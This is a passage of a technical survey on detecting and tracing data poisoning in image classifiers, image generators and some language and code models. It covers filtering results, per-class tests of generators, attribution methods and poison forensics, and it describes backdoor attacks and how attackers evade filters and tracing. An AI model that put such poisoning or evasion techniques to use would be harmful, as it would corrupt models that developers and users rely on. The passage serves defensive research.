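TraceGuard then counts how many of the five rankings place each pair in their top 10%. The count averages 0.5 over the whole dataset, so a group of pairs with an average count of 3 stands out. It picks the ranking whose top pairs also rank high in the others, and then has to choose a cutoff in that ranking.

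For each candidate share p of the dataset, from 1% to 70%, it calculates the contrast c(p), the average count above the cut minus the average below it. Among the cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the highest value of

p(c(p) − 2).

Suppose the top 5% of pairs have a contrast of 3.1 and the top 10% have a contrast of 2.3. The formula gives 0.055 for the top 5% and 0.03 for the top 10%, so TraceGuard selects the top 5% without the developer having to guess the poison rate.

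The last step tries to correct this first selection. If a phrase is common among the selected pairs but rare in the whole dataset, every pair containing it becomes a candidate for removal, including pairs below the cut. TraceGuard also looks for a small group whose feature values are much more extreme than those of the pairs just below it. It then removes the eligible group with the highest contrast, or the first selection if no other group qualifies.

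Against MP-Nav, an attack that teaches a model to confuse one concept with another, this last step raised poison recall from 5% to 100% and reduced false positives from 20% to 4%. Averaging the six percentiles instead of keeping separate rankings let attacks succeed 24–100% of the time, compared with at most 3.2% for TraceGuard with the same number of pairs removed.

### Results against other filters

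Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations and compared it with ten other defences, three of which also filter the data before training. One is an ordinary alignment filter. The others are VDC, which uses a multimodal language model to check whether the image contradicts the text, and Detect-CLIP, which looks for pairs whose representations lie in areas of unusual density. Each cell in the table gives poison recall, then the false positive rate.

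| Attack | Alignment filter | VDC | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% / 5% | 32% / 31% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 5% |
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5% | 14% / 23% | 50% / 5% | 100% / 7% |
| MP-Nav | 0% / 5% | 0% / 23% | 10% / 3% | 100% / 4% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26% / 5% | 90% / 31% | 6% / 5% | 100% / 5% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 94% / 4% | 94% / 31% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 4% |
| Mean of all 19 | 37% / 5% | 47% / 23% | 7% / 4% | 98% / 5% |

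TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4% and never fell below 90%, and its mean false positive rate was 5.4%. Shadowcast and MP-Nav are the closest to class-targeted poisoning, because both use plausible-looking pairs to link one concept to another. The alignment filter detected none of their poisoned pairs.

The other seven defences change how the model trains, repair it afterwards or check its inputs. Some stopped particular attacks about as well but did more harm to the model. RobustIT reduced MP-Nav's success rate by 94.3 points but lowered performance on clean data by 36.8 points. TraceGuard reduced the success rate by 93.7 points and performance on clean data by 14.2.

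Deleting clean data explains only part of the 14-point loss. When Li and colleagues removed the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard detected and kept every clean pair, performance fell even further. The model had apparently also learned something useful from the poisoned pairs.

Removing most of the poisoned pairs didn't always stop the attack. After filtering, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations. But ToxicTextCLIP's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%, even though TraceGuard had removed 91% of the poisoned pairs. Removing all of them in a separate test lowered the success rate to 1.55%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

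None of the 19 attacks targets a text-to-image generator. The models tested match images with text or write text about images, so the results don't show how well TraceGuard would protect a generator. TraceGuard should do well on ordinary dirty-label poison, which puts the image and caption in different neighbourhoods. Nightshade could be much harder to detect, because TraceGuard relies on CLIP, and CLIP-type features often don't reveal Nightshade's perturbations. The neighbours of an altered dog image may well be ordinary dog images with ordinary captions. Silent Branding might also escape detection, because the phrase checks can't find a logo that no caption mentions.

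### Where TraceGuard fails

The main results depend heavily on which pretrained model represents the images and texts. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 tests with four alternatives to the default CLIP model. Their results average 67%, 72%, 63% and 28% recall for the four alternatives. On the MP-Nav attack, three alternatives caught none of the poisoned pairs, and the fourth caught all of them but also flagged 53% of the clean pairs. A developer who doesn't know which attack was used has no obvious way to tell which model will detect it.

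TraceGuard also gave inconsistent results on BadCLIP++. In the main test, it caught all the poisoned pairs, which made up about 0.3% of the dataset. Li and colleagues then drew new samples from the clean and poisoned pairs to vary the poison rate. At all four nonzero rates tested below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but missed every poisoned pair. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. TraceGuard's choice of ranking and cut depends on the whole dataset, so a new sample may have led it to select a different group.

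These failures matter because a class-targeted attack may need to poison much less than 5% of the data. A hundred Nightshade images among 100,000 clean pairs make up only 0.1%. More poison doesn't always make detection easier. For the Concept-Guided Backdoor attack, recall fell from 100% to 3% when the poisoned share of the data rose from 10% to 20%.

When a dataset contains poison from several attacks, poison from one can also keep a filter from catching poison from another. TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison but less than 5% of the other attack's poison when Li and colleagues combined BadCLIP++ with one other attack. When they combined it with three others, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison from each of those three but almost none from BadCLIP++.

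An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can try to evade it. For BadCLIP++, changing both the images and the wording reduced recall from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate without filtering also fell, from 87% to 8%. That fits the idea that hiding the similarities weakens the attack. The Text-Guided Backdoor attack is a counterexample. Using two alternative wordings reduced recall from 100% to 13%, but the attack remained about as effective without filtering. Its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

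TraceGuard also removes data when there is no poison. It deleted 5–10% of each of three clean datasets and 20% of a mixture of clean data from four sources. The method as described always removes some data, because it falls back on its first selection when no other group qualifies. A developer therefore can't treat the removed pairs as evidence of an attack.

In the mixture, TraceGuard deleted 41% of the pairs from CC3M, a set of web images, but only 6% of those from COCO's validation set, a collection of captioned photographs. Concepts that appear mainly in CC3M could therefore lose much of their clean data. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on CC3M alone, it deleted only 5% of the pairs, so a developer who combines several sources may lose less data by filtering each one separately.

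## Can testing the trained model class by class reveal the damage?

If poison gets past the filters, the developer can still look for its effects in the trained model. Class-targeted poisoning suits this kind of test because the fault appears whenever someone asks for the attacked concept. For a classifier, a table of per-class accuracies is enough. For a generator, the tester can use this procedure:

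1. List the concepts to test.
2. Generate several images of each from a simple prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", with different random seeds.
3. Have people or an independent classifier name what each image shows.
4. Count each concept's failures and compare them with those of an earlier version or a separately trained model.

Shan and colleagues tested their 121 concepts this way, usually with 1,000 images each. Their classifier only had to choose among 91 objects or 30 styles. If it had to choose from a whole vocabulary, it would often label a correct picture of a dog "puppy", and the tester would count that as a failure.

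Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, used multiple-choice questions instead. A multimodal language model identifies the object in the image by choosing from the requested object, up to five similar ones, "Others", and "Can not answer", which is for distorted objects. Its judgments of objects agreed with people's 96% of the time. The option for distorted objects is useful here because a generator poisoned with Nightshade sometimes draws dogs with six legs, which a simpler classifier may accept as dogs.

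### How many images the test needs

Suppose a tester generates 10 images for each of the 22,833 concepts that Shan and colleagues found in LAION-Aesthetic. Assume that an undamaged concept fails 8% of the time, the upper limit for clean models in their experiments. If a concept fails with probability p, the chance of at least 7 failures in 10 images is

P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 10.

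For p = 0.08, this probability is about two in a million. If the tester flags every concept with 7 or more failures, they should expect about 0.05 false alarms across the whole vocabulary. They have a 95% chance of flagging a concept that fails 85% of the time, as in SDXL after 100 Nightshade images.

The test takes about 228,000 images. At one second per image, a single graphics processor would need less than three days. A person who took five seconds to name each image would need about 320 hours, so it makes sense to use a classifier first and have people check only the flagged concepts.

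This test is poor at finding partial damage. If poison raises a concept's failure rate from 8% to 30%, the chance of 7 failures in 10 images is only 1%. Generating 100 images of every concept would help, but most of those images would be of undamaged concepts. Adding a second round takes fewer images. The tester generates 100 new images for each concept that failed at least 3 times in the first round, and flags the concept if at least 20 of the new images fail.

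| | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of catching a 30% failure rate | 1% | 61% |
| Chance of catching a 50% failure rate | 17% | 95% |
| Chance of catching an 85% failure rate | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Expected false alarms | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Images generated | 228,000 | 320,000 |

### When some concepts fail anyway

The false alarm figures are too optimistic, because failure rates vary between concepts. Shan and colleagues measured the 8% on common objects and styles. Chen and colleagues tested public models with no known poisoning on 758 everyday terms, with 25 images per term. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed more than 20% of the time on 162 terms (21%), and SDXL Turbo did so on 91 (12%). Their list avoids proper nouns and very specific terms, so the failure rates for a full vocabulary are probably higher.

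If 5% of the 22,833 concepts normally failed half the time, the one-round test would raise nearly 200 false alarms and the two-round test more than 1,000. To avoid this, the tester has to compare each concept's failure rate with its rate in another model.

Such a comparison needs more images. If a concept fails 50% of the time in the old model and 85% in the new one, the difference is 35 points. With n images from each model, the standard error of the difference is

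√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.85 × 0.15 / n).

With 10 images from each, the difference is only 1.8 standard errors, and a difference that large would often occur by chance among thousands of concepts. With 100 images from each, it is 5.7 standard errors.

An earlier version of the same model is the best comparison if the poison arrived in the latest update. If the earlier version was already poisoned, both versions may fail equally often, and comparing them will show nothing. The tester then needs a separately trained model, but such models also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) measured which visual concepts four generators draw too rarely or too often. Stable Diffusion 1.5's results had a correlation of 0.82 with Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but only 0.41 with PixArt's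 and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. For example, only Kandinsky failed to draw a pan when the caption called for one.

The second model should also have different training data. All four of these generators were trained on LAION-5B, so poison in that dataset could have affected them all.

### Training a classifier on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, proposed another way to test a generator. They replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on these images and tested it on real photographs. The classifier's accuracy is the generator's Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). If the generator has learned what each class looks like, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on real images.

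| Source of the training images | CAS | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.7% | 11.8 |

BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2 but a lower CAS. The results for individual classes revealed failures that nobody had reported before. A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images misclassified every real photograph in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images got at least one photograph right in every class.

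This method should also detect class-targeted poisoning. If a poisoned generator draws cats for "dog", the classifier never learns what a dog looks like and will misclassify real dogs. But the classifier also trains on cats labeled both "cat" and "dog", so its accuracy on real cats may fall too. A low score for one class can therefore come from bad images generated for another, so the tester should look at the images before deciding which class is damaged.

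The score is less sensitive to partial damage. Ravuri and Vinyals give the example of a generator that sometimes produces noise and otherwise produces perfect images. A classifier trained on its output could still do well on real photographs, because the noise resembles none of them. If poisoning turned half the "dog" images into grey blurs, the score for dogs might hardly change.

In 2019, the test cost about $15 and took 10 hours. For captioned data, getting correctly labelled photographs of every concept is a bigger obstacle than time or money. ImageNet has them for 1,000 classes, but a tester would have to collect them for most of the 22,833 concepts.

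### FID within a class

Ordinary FID ignores which prompt produced each image. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, analysed a version that compares the images one class at a time. For K equally common classes,

within-class FID = (1/K) Σ FID(real images of class c, generated images of class c).

They also defined a between-class FID, which uses only the average features of each class, and proved that

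FID ≤ within-class FID + between-class FID.

Ordinary FID can therefore be low when the within-class and between-class versions are high. Benny and colleagues showed this by shuffling the labels of a growing share of real images of handwritten digits. FID stayed constant, while the other two got worse.

Benny and colleagues found the same problem in trained generators. The table shows four early generators on CIFAR-10. They scaled FID differently than usual, so these values are comparable only with each other. Twenty people rated how well the images matched the requested class on a scale from 1 to 10.

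| Generator | FID | Within-class FID | Classified as the requested class | People's rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACGAN | 4.23 | 6.84 | 75% | 8.0 |
| CGAN | 4.31 | 7.14 | 70% | 7.0 |
| SGAN | 4.46 | 17.07 | 11% | 2.5 |
| InfoGAN | 5.17 | 14.59 | 66% | 4.2 |

SGAN's images matched the requested class at a rate close to the 10% expected from random guessing, yet its FID was close to those of the best two generators. InfoGAN's results show why a tester shouldn't rely only on a classifier. The classifier assigned the requested class to nearly as many of InfoGAN's images as CGAN's, but people rated InfoGAN's much lower. An image counts as correct if the classifier gives the right class a slightly higher probability than the others, even if the image looks little like a real example of that class.

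The within-class score is still an average over classes, so it can hide one failing class, as overall accuracy can. Benny and colleagues recommend looking at each class before averaging, and a tester searching for poison should do the same.

Scores for individual classes are unreliable when there are few images. Inception represents each image with 2,048 features, and 50 images are far too few to estimate how they vary together. Ravuri and Vinyals warn that FID is also biased in small samples. For ImageNet, Benny and colleagues chose 50 features at random, computed FID from those alone, and averaged the results of 100 trials. A tester can generate as many images as needed, but may have trouble finding enough real ones for a rare concept.

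Researchers only sometimes report results by class. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports FID and a classifier's accuracy for the target class alone. *Free-support Wasserstein Resampling in Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) checks the labels class by class but pools all classes for FID.

### Searching for failures automatically

Ordinary benchmarks test too few concepts to find most attacks. *FineGRAIN* (2025) uses vision-language models to look for 27 kinds of failure in generated images, with 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each. That makes at most 810 prompts, far fewer than the 22,833 concepts in Shan and colleagues' vocabulary.

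Chen and colleagues search more systematically. They test each of the 758 terms alone, such as "dog", then with one attribute, such as "jumping dog", and then with two. If the generator fails on "dog", they skip all the longer prompts about dogs. They also train a small network to predict which prompts will fail, so that they can test those first. This roughly doubled the speed at which the search found failures.

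The first step matters most for class-targeted poisoning, and it takes only 18,950 images per generator. The later steps could reveal attacks on subpopulations, such as green cars, but the full search of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which includes them, took about 11 million images.

Both methods need a list of things to test. Bohacek and colleagues avoided this by letting software find the concepts. They took 10,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-5B and generated a new image from each caption. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image with a few features out of a large set, to break down DINOv2's representations of the images into 32,000 visual concepts. For concept k, they calculated

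δ(k) = σ(average strength in generated images − average strength in real images),

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. They classed concepts below 0.1 as suppressed and those above 0.9 as exaggerated. Bird feeders and DVDs were among the suppressed concepts, and palm trees among the exaggerated ones.

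If a poisoned generator drew cats for "dog", this method could show too few dogs and too many cats even if nobody had thought to test dogs. But a concept that appears in 0.04% of captions would be in only about four of the 10,000 pairs, too few for a reliable average. The averages would also miss an attack that swapped two equally common concepts. Bohacek and colleagues also compared each generated image with the real image for the same caption, which could expose the swap.

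### Concepts and triggers nobody tests

A test can miss an attack on a concept that isn't on the list. Shan and colleagues built their list from dictionary nouns, so it probably omits most artists, brands and private individuals. Damage may spread to a related word that is on the list, but a tester can't rely on that. Adding names and phrases from users' prompts would cover more of what people request. Testing also misses a backdoor unless a test prompt contains the trigger.

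As with audits of training data, the classifier that labels the generated images may itself be poisoned. If it was trained on the same cats captioned "dog", it may label the generator's cats as dogs. Within-class FID can also miss the damage if the "real dogs" come from the poisoned dataset.

To guard against this, the tester can first measure the classifier's accuracy on each class, using photographs that people have labelled carefully. It also helps to use a second classifier trained on different data, and to have people look at a random sample of the images that passed.

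### Changing which features occur together

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together without changing the frequency of either or making any concept fail. One example uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as "male" and "high cheekbones". The attacker replaces some photographs with others from the same source, which changes the shares as follows. The shares after poisoning are calculated from the rounded originals.

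| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High cheekbones, before | 13% | 32% | 45% |
| High cheekbones, after | 42% | 3% | 45% |
| Other cheekbones, before | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Other cheekbones, after | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Men still make up 42% of the photographs, and 45% of people still have high cheekbones. But all the men now have high cheekbones, and very few of the others do. Every photograph can have correct labels, so checking the labels one photograph at a time wouldn't reveal the attack.

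In general, the attacker adds a share ε to the photographs with both features and to those with neither, and removes ε from each of the other two groups. If the features were independent before, with frequencies u and v, their correlation afterwards is

ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v)).

If each feature appears in half the images, replacing 10% of the dataset gives ε = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2.

Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. In the cheekbone experiment, poisoning changed the correlation in the generated images from −0.14 to 0.44 for a GAN and from −0.06 to 0.16 for a diffusion model. FID was nearly the same for clean and poisoned models.

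They also found no significant change in how often each feature appeared, but this evidence is weaker. In one comparison, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from about 6% to 51% across the 20 models. With so much variation, the test could easily have missed a modest change caused by the poison.

The attack needs far more poison than Nightshade does. In the cheekbone example, the attacker replaced 58% of the dataset. For another pair of features, an open mouth and lipstick, the effect became significant only when the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data. The generators produced small images without text prompts, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a text-to-image model.

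To find such an attack, a tester has to check pairs of features. The 22,833 concepts form about 261 million pairs, and the attacker may choose features that nobody has labelled. Testing a short list is still practical, because a developer who cares about 100 features, such as occupations and skin tones, has only 4,950 pairs to check.

### Why a failing concept may not be poisoned

Generators often draw a concept badly because their training data has few examples of it. Chen and colleagues counted how often each term appeared in a million image-caption pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, and found that the terms the model drew badly tended to be rarer. Bohacek and colleagues also found larger errors for concepts that are rare in real images. But scarcity doesn't explain every failure. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew "badminton" and "sensor" badly even though both were fairly common,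 perhaps because the training images were poor or the concepts are hard to draw.

Safety measures can have similar effects. A developer who removes violent or sexual images before training may also remove most examples of some harmless concepts. Training a finished model to follow people's preferences can also change what it draws. Bohacek and colleagues found that one such method, DPO, brought Stable Diffusion 1.5's images closer to real ones on average, but that average wouldn't show whether a single concept got worse.

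Honest labelling errors are the hardest to tell apart from poisoning. If a shop's software captions thousands of pictures of jugs "vase", the result is the same as from a dirty-label attack. Testing the model can't show whether someone did it on purpose.

Some signs make one explanation more likely than the others:

| Cause | Typical signs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Earlier versions also failed, and the images are distorted or varied | How many good examples the concept has |
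| Safety measures | The failure began when a filter or later training step changed, and related sensitive concepts also fail | Which examples the filter removed |
| Honest label errors | The generator draws something with a similar name or appearance | A sample of the captions and their sources |
| Poisoning | A common concept suddenly fails, and the generator keeps drawing the same unrelated thing | New examples whose captions mention the concept |

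None of these signs is conclusive. SDXL Turbo drew paper airplanes when Chen and colleagues asked for a paper helicopter, so a generator can repeat the same substitution without any known attack. An attacker can also choose a substitute that looks like an ordinary error, such as wolves for "husky". The number of examples can mislead too, because a count of captions that mention "dog" includes any cat images that an attacker has captioned "dog".

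## Once one class fails, can the responsible training data be found?

Once tests have confirmed that a classifier mistakes trucks for cars, or that a generator draws cats when prompted for "dog", the developer can try to trace the failure to training data using data attribution methods. These methods score each training example by how much it contributed to a chosen output.

The most direct method is to leave out one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Doing this for every example is impractical. LD-CC, which Shan and colleagues trained on a million pairs to test Nightshade, takes eight days to train on one graphics processor, so retraining it once for each pair would take about 22,000 years on that processor. Some methods retrain on random subsets instead, but they typically need tens of thousands of retrainings, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion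 Models* (2025).

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. It calculates how the trained parameters would shift if the example counted very slightly less in the training loss, then scales up that shift to the example's full weight. For one of n training examples, the estimated change in the loss on a test example is

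change in test loss ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

- g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i. It describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes.
- g_test is the same gradient for the test example.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse gives more weight to changes in the parameters that do little harm to the other training examples.

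A negative result means leaving out example i would lower the test loss, so the example contributed to the failure. Training on a truck labelled "car" makes the model more likely to classify trucks as cars, while training on a correctly labelled truck makes this less likely. The gradients of these two examples point in roughly opposite directions, so the mislabelled truck tends to get a negative result. A developer can trace the failure of a whole class by using the average gradient over many misclassified test trucks.

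Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and found that, for the 500 most influential examples, they closely matched the results of actual retraining. But the formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of deep networks. The Hessian also has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so Koh and Liang approximate its effect without computing the whole matrix.

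In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used influence functions to search for backdoor poison in CIFAR-10, but precision and recall both stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a cheaper approximation that works better on deep networks:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's output for each training example.
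2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it. This roughly preserves the similarities between gradients.
3. Treat the shortened gradients as the inputs to a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier with a well-tested formula for the effect of leaving out an example.
4. Repeat this with a few separately trained models and combine the results.

Leaving out two correction terms, the score of training example i for one model is

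φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i (1 − p_i),

where φ is the shortened gradient for the output under study, φ_i is the one for example i, and Φ contains those of all the training examples. The model gives example i's label a probability of p_i, so an example that the model already fits almost perfectly gets a score near zero.

To check such scores, Park and colleagues train new models on random subsets of the data. They predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs, so an LDS of 1 means the predictions rank the models in exactly the right order. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK did as well as a method that retrains thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

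Park and colleagues warn against judging attribution by eye, because a training image can look very similar to a test image but have little effect on how the model classifies it.

### Attribution for diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image in many steps, and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) notes that a training example's relevance may vary from step to step. Researchers have tried several ways to address this. D-TRAK, a 2024 version of TRAK, changes the output and loss used to compute the gradients, which improves its LDS. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) calculates how a training example affects the direction in which the model removes noise, without first estimating the change in the model's parameters.

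*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds noise to a generated image and estimates how leaving out a training example would change the model's next step. To save computation, it trains a second network to rank the training examples using the generator's internal activations.

These methods mostly explain a particular image, which is broader than what a developer investigating poison needs. Suppose a generator draws a cat for "dog". Thousands of correctly captioned cat pictures taught it to draw cats, so they may rank as high as the poison. The developer needs to find the examples that connected the word "dog" to cats. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) is closer to this goal because it attributes individual concepts to training examples. Another option might be to score each training example's influence on the same picture under the prompts "dog" and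 "cat", then look for the examples whose scores differ most.

A developer can test a ranking by deleting the top examples, retraining the generator and checking whether it still draws cats for "dog". Retraining after deleting the same number of random examples provides a comparison. This requires at least two retrainings, and measuring LDS usually takes 100 to 500. The first Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train, so 100 full runs would cost $60 million. Training on smaller subsets would cost less, but such tests are practical only for small generators or short fine-tuning runs. A good LDS also shows only that a method predicts the effect of random deletions, not that it would rank a few hundred poisoned pairs at the top.

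Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested deletion and retraining on a larger scale, using language models. In *Follow the Gradient*, they scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe responses. Scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs, partly because the method leaves out the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of the network. They then deleted the highest-scoring 20% and trained models from three families on the rest. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack that gets models to comply with harmful requests, fell by up to 22%.

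The same method was less consistent at finding insecure code. Reddy and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar secure ones and looked for the examples that had made two models behave harmfully on unrelated topics. The AUROC was 0.865 for one model but only 0.604 for the other.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data. It also warns that a language model's gradient size depends heavily on text length, which can distort rankings.

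### When each example has only a small effect

Poisoned examples work as a group, so each one may have almost no measurable effect. With 160 clean "dog" pairs and 750 poisoned ones, the earlier formula, m / (n + m) for n clean and m poisoned pairs, predicts that the generator will produce cats for 82.4% of "dog" requests. Leaving out one poisoned pair lowers this by only 0.02 percentage points, which is probably less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

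Adding up the effects of single examples also gives the wrong total. In this example, 750 times the effect of one pair is about 14.5 points, but deleting all 750 would lower the rate by the full 82.4 points. After the first few deletions, the remaining poison still outnumbers the clean pairs, so most of the improvement comes from the later deletions.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) describes the same weakness in influence functions, which can be inaccurate when removing a group of examples changes the parameters a lot. Adding terms for interactions between examples improved the estimates for linear models. Even when the estimated effects are the wrong size, a ranking can still be useful if the poisoned examples score higher than the clean ones.

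### Poison forensics

Shan and colleagues avoid the problem by testing groups of examples. Their method, poison forensics, starts with the failed model, its training data and one input that it got wrong:

1. For each training example, compute how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example. To represent forgetting, use a target that gives every class the same probability.
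2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it to give equal probabilities for one cluster while still predicting the given labels for the rest of the training data. This approximates unlearning the cluster.
4. Give the copy the input that failed. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
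5. Split the remaining examples again, and repeat until there is no innocent cluster left to set aside. The remaining examples are the suspected poison.

If F is the original model, F⁻ the copy, x the input that failed and y the wrong answer, the cluster is innocent when

loss(F(x), y) ≥ loss(F⁻(x), y).

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model's average loss for the wrong answer was 0.09. The loss fell to 0.02 after a copy of the model unlearned a clean cluster of training data, and rose to 6.91 after a copy unlearned a poisoned cluster. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 91%, 98% and 0.1% for the wrong answer.

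The table shows six of the nine main experiments. The image backdoor attacks used a 10% poison rate. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are clean-label attacks that each target a single input.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Poison recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Physical backdoor | Photos of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
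| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | Software files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The examples that the method missed seem to have mattered little. In the physical backdoor experiment, repeating the attack without them lowered its success rate by 0.08%. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

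Shan and colleagues also tested 100 ordinary classification errors for each dataset, and the method attributed none of them to poison. The method could therefore help a developer tell poisoning from a shortage of data. It probably wouldn't separate poisoning from accidental labelling errors, because a model learns from both in the same way.

None of these attacks made a whole class fail, and class-targeted poisoning may cause a problem in the first step. The calculation in that step doesn't use labels, so correctly labelled trucks and trucks labelled "car" could end up in the same cluster. The method might then return most of the trucks in the dataset. With dirty-label poison, the developer could sort the returned trucks by label and inspect the ones labelled "car".

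### Tracing failures in generators

No one seems to have published a test of poison forensics on an image generator. The method relies on class probabilities, so a version for generators would need other ways to represent forgetting an example and to measure confidence in the wrong image.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested poison forensics on a code-completion model. In most experiments, the attacker added 20 backdoored files to 80,000 clean ones. Poison forensics missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack and the type of insecure code. Gao and colleagues think clustering fails because backdoored code looks normal. The low poison rate, about 0.025% of the dataset, may also have contributed.

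CodeTracer starts from the faulty output. A language model describes what is unsafe about the code, a search finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model decides which of them are unsafe in the same way. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. In one experiment, 40 of the 60 files it flagged were clean, but a person could review all 60. Removing the flagged files reduced attack success rates to 3% or less.

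A developer could search for image poison in a similar way. If a generator draws cats for "dog", the developer can look for training images that resemble those cats but have captions that mention dogs. For Nightshade, the search would have to compare the features the generator uses, because the altered images still look like dogs.

### Matching text to training documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler search to language models. It searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that exactly match parts of a model's output. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the training text, to find these passages without reading the whole dataset. It then ranks the documents that contain them by how well their words match the output.

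A text match proves only that the words were in the training data. If a poisoned model makes a false claim about a drug, the matching document might quote the claim to refute it. The model might also have learned the claim from documents that phrase it differently. To show that a document caused the failure, the developer would have to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. But removing one document may have no effect if hundreds of others make the same claim.

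Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace worked well on seven-token snippets but was poor at finding the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the text into shorter matches, which many unrelated documents may contain.

Where a match occurs in the output also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a language model's answers to moral questions. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decision, so the matches provided little evidence about where the decisions came from.

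### Attackers who try to avoid tracing

An attacker who knows that the developer may cluster gradients can try to make the poison's gradients look like those of clean examples. Shan and colleagues tested this with a backdoor in a face classifier. As the poison's gradients moved closer to the clean ones, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, but poison recall fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%. When the gradients moved even closer, the attack failed completely.

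*UTrace* (2024), however, describes attacks that can evade tracing by approximate unlearning, including some that weren't designed to. It also proves that tracing poison to a data supplier can fail even if the developer retrains from scratch without that supplier's data. This test may not work well if several suppliers contributed poison. For example, if two suppliers each added 750 poisoned pairs to the 160 clean ones, removing either supplier would only lower the predicted failure rate from 90% to 82%.

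An attacker can also try to frame an innocent supplier by submitting an input designed to make the method attribute the failure to that supplier's data. Shan et al. and Gao et al. recommend having a person review the result. Framing is less of a risk with class-targeted poisoning, because the developer can start from ordinary test examples instead of an input that someone reported.

### Repairing the model

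The developer can remove the suspected poison and retrain, but the examples the search missed may be enough to cause the fault again. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) describes this problem for backdoors. It also applies to class-targeted attacks, since as few as 100 Nightshade images can make SDXL fail on a concept.

Returning to an earlier version of the model avoids this, as long as that version predates the poison. The developer can find a suitable version by testing the saved ones on the failed class. But the model loses everything it has learned since then, and the next update will bring the failure back if the poison is still in the training data. Training the damaged model on more clean data may not help much, since Nightshade's effects largely persisted after training on 200,000 random clean pairs.

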